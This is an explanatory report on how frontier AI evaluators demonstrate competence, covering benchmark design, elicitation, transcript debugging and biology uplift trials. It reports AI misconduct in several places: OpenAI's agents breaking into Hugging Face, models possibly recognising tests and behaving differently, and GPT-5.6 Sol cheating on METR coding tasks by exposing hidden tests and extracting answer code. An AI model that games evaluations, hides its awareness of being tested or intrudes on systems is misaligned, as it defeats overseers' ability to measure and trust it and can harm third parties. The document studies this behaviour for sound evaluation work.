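# Competence standards for teams that evaluate frontier AI

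## What competence means for people who evaluate advanced AI

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what one of the most capable current AI systems can do, tends to do, or could help people do. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test how capable it is in a field such as hacking or biology. Others look for problematic behaviour, such as lying or doing work nobody assigned, and others examine the developer's safety procedures.

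The UK's AI Security Institute described the main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in 2024. In automated tests, a model answers large sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer. In red teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and safeguards by hand. A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system. Much of this work depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tool-building and extra training to bring out what a model can do. The institute planned on one to two weeks for a light automated check, including reporting, and several weeks for the most thorough testing.

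Developers have their own teams to test their models, but third-party evaluators work outside the company whose system they assess. Some are government bodies, like the AI Security Institute, and some are commercial firms, such as Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Others are nonprofits, including METR, which studies how far AI agents can work on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three independent laboratories among its partners, and said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

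Major decisions depend on what evaluators report. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on, according to the company's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The post adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Governments also use the results to see which risks are emerging and where to prepare. However, the results do not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that the science was too young for that, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in autumn 2026 were still saying much the same.

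### Competence at three levels

Competence in evaluating advanced AI is the ability to do a defined kind of evaluation well enough for others to rely on the conclusions. Someone who is excellent at breaking into networks may not be able to judge whether a chatbot manipulates its users. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government designates or licenses as qualified to assess AI systems. They argue that designation should cover particular categories of work and "not universal competence", so a body qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities.

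An individual evaluator can fail by misreading a sound result. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so an analyst who sees an accurate but poor score in one area would be wrong to report that the model would be of little help to attackers. It is also easy to overstate what a model can do. If engineers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, the score will be too high, which is why the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

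Reading results well becomes harder when evaluators delegate part of the reading to AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and far more material than they could read. In their report, they acknowledged relying heavily on AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who rely on AI in this way also need to be able to catch its misreadings, and a degree or a publication list gives little sign of whether they can.

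A team whose members all do good work can still fail if none of them has a skill that the evaluation needs. Anthropic advises developers to pair measurement specialists with people who know the subject, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company separately warns that refusal rates alone give an incomplete picture of safety in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Engineers working without a clinician, for example, might count every refusal as a pass. A model that turned away every person in crisis would then score very well, even if the sampling and statistics were faultless. A team may need a wide range of knowledge. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cover topics from privacy and mental health to cyber security and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed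 to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Competence also depends on the organisation, which can employ skilled people and still lack internal review, adequate security or anyone with the authority to stop a test. Even an experienced evaluator can have a security weakness. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, and neither incident casts doubt on its measurements. Still, an evaluator that handles unreleased models and company secrets has to protect them, however good its research. Ryan reported that, after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that remained.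 A lone tester who notices trouble can't take such steps unless the employer has decided in advance who may halt a run.

### Qualification, independence, access and method validity

In public debate, people often confuse competence with four other things. Qualifications are what people offer as evidence of competence, such as degrees, publications, years of work or certificates. Independence depends on an evaluator's ties to the company under assessment. Access is what the company lets the evaluator see and use, and for how long. Method validity is whether a method can support the conclusion people draw from it, however skilled its user.

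A team can have qualifications, independence, access or a valid method without having the other three. Suppose the question is whether a new model would help an untrained person work with a dangerous virus. Four virologists with doctorates, paid by the developer, spend an afternoon testing the model through its public chat window with a quiz they wrote that morning. They have only qualifications. A citizens' group that takes no company money but has no biologist uses the same quiz and the same chat window, so it has only independence. The developer's software engineers can open every internal version of the model, but they are not independent, have no training in biology and use the same quiz, so they have only access. A fourth group borrows a well-tested experimental protocol. Its method is valid, but its members have no relevant training, live on the developer's fees and see only the public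 product. Any of these groups might be able to do the evaluation, but none has yet shown that it can.

Real cases are more mixed, and in them the four can conflict. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR said that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Few would conclude from this that METR lacks skill. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such ties are almost unavoidable because people with the expertise will have met during their careers. If he is right, a strict rule on independence would shrink the pool of competent evaluators, at least for some years. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that people who share a social circle with developers may also share their assumptions about which risks count, and that nobody should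 assume professional credentials are enough to guard against such bias. They note that forensic scientists had to build safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions had not been enough.

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra model shows that a skilled team can still lack sufficient access. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received four, NPR reported. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. More time would have let SecureBio's biologists conclude more, without any change in their competence. With the time they had, competence could only help them narrow the question to one they could answer in four days and publish the shortfall.

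Skill also cannot make up for a method that is unable to answer the question. Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model that is about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wants deeper access to developers, so it has an interest in this argument. But the reasoning holds, since nobody can observe a past event in training by testing the finished model. More troublingly, models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case even careful evaluators with good access could reach false conclusions.

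Competence and method validity are largely separate, but a competent evaluator ought to notice when a method does not fit the question and say so. In the self-harm example, a clinician on the team would probably have objected to counting refusals. Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. For some questions, a competent team can do no more than explain why nobody can answer them yet.

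### Three kinds of evidence

Credentials are the easiest evidence of competence to collect, because a regulator or developer can check degrees, publications, past employment and certificates before any work begins. They establish that a person has studied virology or run a security team. But they are a weak guide to whether that person can elicit a language model's abilities or will interpret an ambiguous score correctly, and they provide almost no evidence about the team as a whole or its employer.

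Documented working practice covers plans that evaluators write before testing, records of later changes, internal review, security procedures, and disclosures of access and conflicts of interest. It can reveal a good deal about teams and organisations. Outsiders know about the four days from SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. But evaluators mostly write these records about themselves, and a team can follow its procedures carefully and still reach a wrong answer.

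Measured performance is the most direct evidence of competence, because someone watches the evaluator do the task and compares the result with a standard set in advance. Forensic laboratories do this through proficiency testing, often using cases whose answers the organiser knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators, who would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Where feasible, organisers would hide test cases in routine work so that evaluators could not make a special effort on them. This evidence is harder to produce than the other kinds because it requires AI systems with known faults or abilities. Evaluators who succeed on planted cases may also miss a danger that nobody has seen before. A high score proves little if the method is invalid, since it may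 show only that the evaluator applies a bad method consistently.

### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development. He proposed as a first step embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same month. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an arrangement in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. More than 100 researchers and practitioners replied the same day with an open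 letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which treats independence and "deep relevant technical expertise" as separate requirements.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the voluntary accord, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. California and Illinois had already gone further that year by passing laws on outside evaluators and auditors.

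The companies then began to fill the posts. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

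Most of the argument since has been about access and control. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in an NPR story that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

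Evaluators' qualifications have received less attention, even though developers choose their own evaluators. In November, Kalkar and colleagues reported that there are currently no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. They also found that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

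## Automated tests of model capability: the skills each step requires

Nobody accredits AI evaluators yet, but governments have begun to agree on how evaluators should carry out one common kind of test, the automated evaluation of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance on these tests as *Best Practice*. This is the Network's first completed guidance document and is for third-party evaluators, according to the post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

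The tasks in these tests may be multiple-choice or open-ended. Evaluators call a ready-made set of tasks a benchmark. The Network started with this method partly because it expects new third-party evaluators to do the same.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff and has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST (2026) reported that Network members had already reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Their document lists what evaluators should do at each step but not the skills they need, though most of those can be inferred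 from the tasks.

### Deciding what to measure

An evaluator first has to establish what the test is for. A company choosing between two models needs different evidence from a government that wants to know whether one of them could help criminals break into networks. In an example from the Network, a firm testing an AI system for hiring might care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones. Someone on the team has to ask the people who will use the result what they would do differently because of it. AISI reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute, advises evaluators to settle this before anything else.

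An inexperienced team may run a familiar benchmark first and look for a purpose afterwards. A reviewer can catch this if the team preregistered the work, meaning it wrote down and approved its plan before testing the model. If the report gives a purpose that the plan lacks, or leaves out a test the plan included, the reviewer should ask why.

Next, the team defines the ability the test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The Network wants a definition precise enough to test, a statement of what it excludes, and separate measurements for any component skills. This takes domain expertise and training in measurement.

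A recent chemistry benchmark shows how easily people can slip from one definition to another. Scale AI developed DualChem in partnership with NIST's AI centre. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as synthesis and molecular design, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from using a model. The accuracy figures alone don't measure this, because a novice might not know which question to ask or might not notice which answers were wrong.

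The Network asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. A reviewer could test the team's answer by asking an outside chemist what a novice would need besides correct answers. The Network also warns that automation leads evaluators to test whatever a machine can grade easily, even when the concern is something else.

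The team should choose a benchmark only after doing this. Many public ones come preinstalled in evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot, so it is easy to pick a bad one. A benchmark may be so easy that all the leading models score near the top. Its questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score could reflect memorization. The Network therefore tells evaluators to read the questions themselves where they can, and to check how the benchmark's makers built and validated it.

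The answer key may also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that solved a task and expressed confidence could look overconfident because the key had the wrong answer. When the Princeton researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Reviewers who know the subject can find such errors by working through a sample of questions before looking at the key. They can check for leaked questions by comparing the model's score on the test with its score on new, private questions of similar difficulty.

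### Designing the protocol

The protocol sets out which tasks the model will get, how the prompts will look, how often the model may try and how the grader will score it. Writing a protocol requires skill in experimental design and some statistics. The Network says evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but it does not require identical prompts. When the aim is to compare what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits one and confuses another makes the comparison unfair. A reviewer can ask how each model scores with a second wording. This matters because the Princeton University researchers found that agents which coped well with real technical faults could still fail when someone rephrased an instruction.

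The rule for combining attempts can change a score even more than the wording. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in five, so its average score is 20%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and accepts any success, the model has a 67% chance of passing. If at least three of the five must succeed, the chance drops to 6%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Accepting any success makes sense when the worry is that a patient attacker could eventually get a dangerous answer. The same rule would be badly misleading for a company that plans to let the model issue refunds unsupervised. A reviewer who has the result of every attempt can recalculate the score under another rule and check whether the conclusion still holds.

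Sources disagree somewhat about how many attempts to require. The Network lets evaluators weigh extra attempts against their budget. The Princeton researchers, who studied 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and gave each task five attempts, urged NIST to treat repetition as a basic requirement. They point out that two models can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can plan around only the first model's weaknesses. This is a strong argument for repeating tests of agents that will act without supervision. A small team that only wants to compare average ability may reasonably spend the same money on more tasks instead.

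Open-ended answers also need a grader. If the grader is a language model, the team must evaluate it too, because it may be biased. The team needs subject specialists to help write the scoring guide, and it needs to compare the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. A reviewer can repeat that comparison by having specialists mark a fresh set of answers without seeing the grader's marks.

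### Elicitation: bringing out what the model can do

During elicitation, the evaluator's skill directly affects the score. The Network describes elicitation as an experimental process in which evaluators adjust the test until it measures the ability they care about. If they want to know how a model performs in ordinary use, rather than the most it can do, they should not give it help that real users would lack.

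The evaluator starts with perhaps two to five tasks and closely reads what the model does with them. The model may have misinterpreted the instructions or put a correct answer in a format that the grader rejects. The evaluator then moves to a larger "tuning set" and tries changes such as clearer instructions, a different layout or more attempts. They can also raise the reasoning effort, which lets the model do more working before it answers, or adjust the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. They record each change, the reason for it and its effect. After tuning, they lock the settings and run the model on a separate "evaluation set" that nobody has looked at during tuning.

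The Network calls failing to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Part of the reason is that a prompt can score well by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. If the results vary independently, the best-scoring prompt will typically score about 63%. An evaluator who reports that figure has mistaken luck for good elicitation, because the same prompt would score around 50% on new tasks.

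Keeping the sets apart makes the reported score less precise because it rests on fewer tasks. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, which leaves 40 to 60 tasks from a 200-task benchmark. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically varies by chance, would be between 6.5 and 8 percentage points. With all 200 tasks, it would be about 3.5. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Someone on the team must know enough statistics to depart from the rule sensibly.

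Evaluators also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on. If a model refuses every question about malware, that is some evidence about the product on sale, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Reporting a low score with safeguards on as evidence that the model lacks the ability would therefore be a serious error. The Network doesn't prescribe a choice, but it asks evaluators to say whether safeguards were on, explain why, and describe any attempts to bypass them.

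Weak elicitation is hard to spot because a low score could also mean that the model lacks the capability. The tuning records help, since a team that tried two prompts and stopped has probably not found the model's limit. A stronger check is to give a second team the same tuning tasks and a fixed amount of time, then run both teams' final settings on unseen tasks. If the second team's settings score much higher, the first score was too low. The unseen tasks would also show if the first score was too high because the settings were overfitted to the tuning tasks.

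Test results depend on budget as well as skill. The Network refers evaluators to work published in 2025 by AISI, which found that models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when evaluators gave them larger budgets. But the Network's own document gives no figures for this or any other gain from elicitation, so new evaluators cannot learn from it how large an improvement to expect or when further effort stops being worthwhile. This omission is awkward because the EU's Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art elicitation.

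### Code, runs and records

Writing the evaluation code takes ordinary software engineering skills. The Network recommends numbering each version, building the test from interchangeable parts and documenting known limitations. Without version numbers, a team may change the grader after testing one model and before testing the next, then report a difference between the models that came from the code. Version numbers also let a reviewer rerun the code behind each score.

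Running the test mainly requires discipline. Evaluators should begin with small trial runs and check that the software records everything before paying for the full run. They should label each log so that nobody later confuses a trial with the final test. A hurried team might keep only the average score and lose the transcripts, which are the complete records of what the model received and produced. To check the run, the reviewer picks a number from the report and traces it back through the logs to individual answers.

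Outside reviewers may not get everything they need to check the records. AISI reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency but accepts that evaluators should withhold some details, such as data on chemical and biological hazards. For the most dangerous subjects, a proper check may require a reviewer with security clearance as well as technical skill.

### Debugging a plausible score

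Debugging continues throughout the run. It takes someone who understands the software, someone who understands the subject, and a willingness to read many dull transcripts. The Network lists several problems to look for. The model may misread instructions or refuse harmless tasks. It may find a solution file left in the test environment. The company hosting the model may have compressed it or limited how much text it can handle, which can weaken its performance without any visible error.

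For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and a model can solve half of them, so it should score 50%. If a software fault makes 30 tasks impossible to solve, the model solves half of the other 170 and scores 42.5%. If it also refuses 17 of those 170 because their wording sounds dangerous, it solves half of the remaining 153 and scores about 38%.

The statistics would not reveal either fault. The standard error would still be about 3.5 points, and a careful evaluator would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 45%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the true figure of 50% lies outside it. A benchmark four times as large with the same proportion of faults would give a narrower interval, about 35% to 42%, that still excludes the true figure. A more elaborate statistical model can often quantify uncertainty more precisely, as NIST showed in a separate publication, AI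 800-3, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. But no such method can show that a task was impossible unless someone supplies that information.

Reading the transcripts could reveal it. About 124 of the 200 tasks ended in failure. If a reviewer draws ten of those transcripts at random, there is about a 94% chance that at least one comes from a broken task, and nearly an 80% chance that at least one contains a refusal. Most people would recognise a refusal, but a broken task may look like any other failure to a reader who doesn't know how to solve it. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from the AI evaluation company Irregular, recommends that every evaluation have a known, well-defined solution. A reviewer can then find the 30 broken tasks by running the known solutions through the test software, because the solutions to those tasks would fail too.

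Faults can also cancel each other out. If the model in the example found hidden answers to 24 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, its score would return to about 50%. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to notice a badly hosted model, but a score that matches the developer's may still reflect several errors.

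Evaluators have no reliable way to rule out that a model has recognised the test. The Network cautions that a model may notice without ever saying so, and asks evaluators to report any signs of recognition and discuss what they mean for the result.

### When the score depends on how evaluators count cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

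METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal tests that it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

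| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Each way of treating cheating depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Counting it as failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly, although it may have taken a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

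METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement, although its standard rule would have allowed it to report 11.3 hours without further comment. It still had to assess the danger, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the best existing systems, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. This conclusion was reasonable, but part of the evidence for it came from the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change any of them.

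The Network tells evaluators how to look for cheating, for example by scanning transcripts with a language model and checking the results against human labels. It gives no rule for scoring the cases they find, and a universal rule would probably not help much. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two capable teams could get different rates from the same model, and only a comparison between laboratories would show how different. A reviewer has no correct answer to check METR's estimate against, but can ask whether the team defined cheating before seeing the results, whether people read the transcripts that the software flagged, and whether the report showed how much the estimate depended on how the team scored cheating.

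### What the guidance leaves out

The Network limited its document to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. The document does not cover building new evaluations, red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, or assessments in which experts judge whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level. The Network says many of the document's practices also apply to agentic tests, but it refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties particular to them. METR's measurement was an agentic test. AISI says the Network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in future guidance.

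Human uplift studies are missing too. NIST published a first draft on that subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in the name of its AI centre.

The Network also excludes the interpretation of results. In the invented example, its advice could help a team discover that a score of 38% should have been 50%, but not decide whether a model that solves half the tasks is dangerous. NIST AI 800-2 goes somewhat further, since its third part asks evaluators to analyse uncertainty, share details of the test and qualify their claims. But deciding what a score means for public safety also takes knowledge of attackers, defences and the harm in question.

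The Network's advice is voluntary and sets no requirements for staff. It tells evaluators to draw on subject expertise when they argue that a benchmark relates to a real threat, and it expects domain experts to help develop scoring guides. But it does not say what makes someone an expert, how many a team needs or who should approve the results. These gaps matter more because organisations that lack expertise are likely to use automated benchmarks, which NIST suggests may be particularly useful to those short of time, expertise or resources. A team with no cyber specialist can install a public hacking benchmark and get a score, but it may have nobody who can tell whether a task is broken or just hard.

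## Experiments with human participants: biology uplift and persuasion

A model can score well on an automated biology test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. To find out how much it helps, evaluators have to run a human uplift study. The strongest kind is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI system. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their results probably comes from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for this work because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

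### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

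The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods themselves.

The main question in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was how many people would complete all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, with the widest gap in cell culture (69% against 55%), but did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%).

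After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made success somewhat less likely, or more than twice as likely.

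### Who supplied the skills

The trial needed at least seven kinds of competence, and the paper's methods, author list and acknowledgements show roughly where each came from.

| Competence | What the trial needed it for | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | Choosing realistic tasks and defining success | Active Site's staff, with virologists on an advisory board |
| Biosafety | Choosing harmless materials and supervising beginners | A biosafety committee and trained safety officers |
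| Trial design | Random assignment, blinding and rules for dropouts | Five of the authors, an independent statistician and a three-person adjudication committee |
| Statistics | Sample size, analysis plan and modelling | Four of the authors |
| Research ethics | Consent, and the risks of publishing | An outside review board, Advarra, and the advisory board |
| Recruitment and operations | Finding 153 people and keeping them for 39 sessions | Active Site's staff and several outside firms |
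| Knowledge of the models | Selecting models, training users and keeping AI away from the control group | Active Site's staff, probably with help from the six AI companies that assisted the study |

Ten of the twelve authors worked at Active Site, one at METR and one independently. Five designed the study, eight collected data and four analysed it. Only Alyssa Mathiowetz did all three. Two of the four analysts neither designed the study nor collected data. The author list gives roles and employers but no degrees, so it is better evidence of who did the work than of their training.

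The scientists who judged the samples were not supposed to know which group had produced them, because that knowledge could have influenced borderline decisions. Two coordinators who took no part in design, assessment or analysis therefore collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. An independent statistician did the random assignment. One scientist working alone, however gifted, could not have kept these roles separate, so competence here belonged partly to the organisation.

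Biosafety and ethics also limited what the trial could show. The team kept the tasks biologically unconnected and used low-risk materials so that nobody could make anything dangerous. No participant therefore carried one project through from beginning to end, and Hong and colleagues caution that the results don't show whether a novice could. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists ethical limits on realistic trials as a main difficulty in studying malicious tasks. It recommends checking how closely a safe substitute resembles the real task, which requires people who know both the biology and the threat.

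In automated tests the evaluator does the elicitation, but here the novices did it themselves after a four-hour course, so the results depended partly on how well they knew the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failing experiment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped much, but better training might have. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

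Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the study took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He thinks the main obstacle to more trials is talent, "especially excellent ops", rather than money. The team had to get ethics approval, equip a laboratory and keep participants coming back. They did this well, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But the trial was slow enough that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

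The trial also raises a question about independence, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

### How many participants the trial needed

With only nine people completing the core tasks, the trial could not have reliably detected even a large effect. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Evaluators commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

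n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Putting in the rates gives:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 318

The trial needed roughly 320 people in each of its two groups but had about 76. With 76, the same test would have detected a doubling about 28% of the time. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, but it would still have needed about 250 people per group. They calculated that their test had about 36% power to detect a slightly smaller effect.

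The team used proper statistical methods to calculate its sample size, but its assumptions were far too optimistic. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, a gap that needs only about 75 people per group, even for 90% power. It also expected 58.5% of the internet group to complete the DNA task and 42% to produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With the same formula, those predictions would have required about 115 people per group.

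Virologists know how hard the work is for virologists, and statisticians have to rely on others for success rates. The team did not know how complete beginners would do, and Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilot studies could help them find out.

### What a team without a statistician might conclude

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The AI group's success rate was lower (5.2%, against 6.6%), but it would have been higher if just two more people in that group had succeeded. It would therefore be a mistake to report that AI does not help novices or that it holds them back. A company that took "no significant difference" to mean "no danger" could release a model based on a trial that probably would not have detected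 the danger.

A team hoping for the opposite result could also find it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The difference among all participants was not significant (P = 0.059). Leaving out people who stopped coming weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias, because access to AI could affect who stays. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%.

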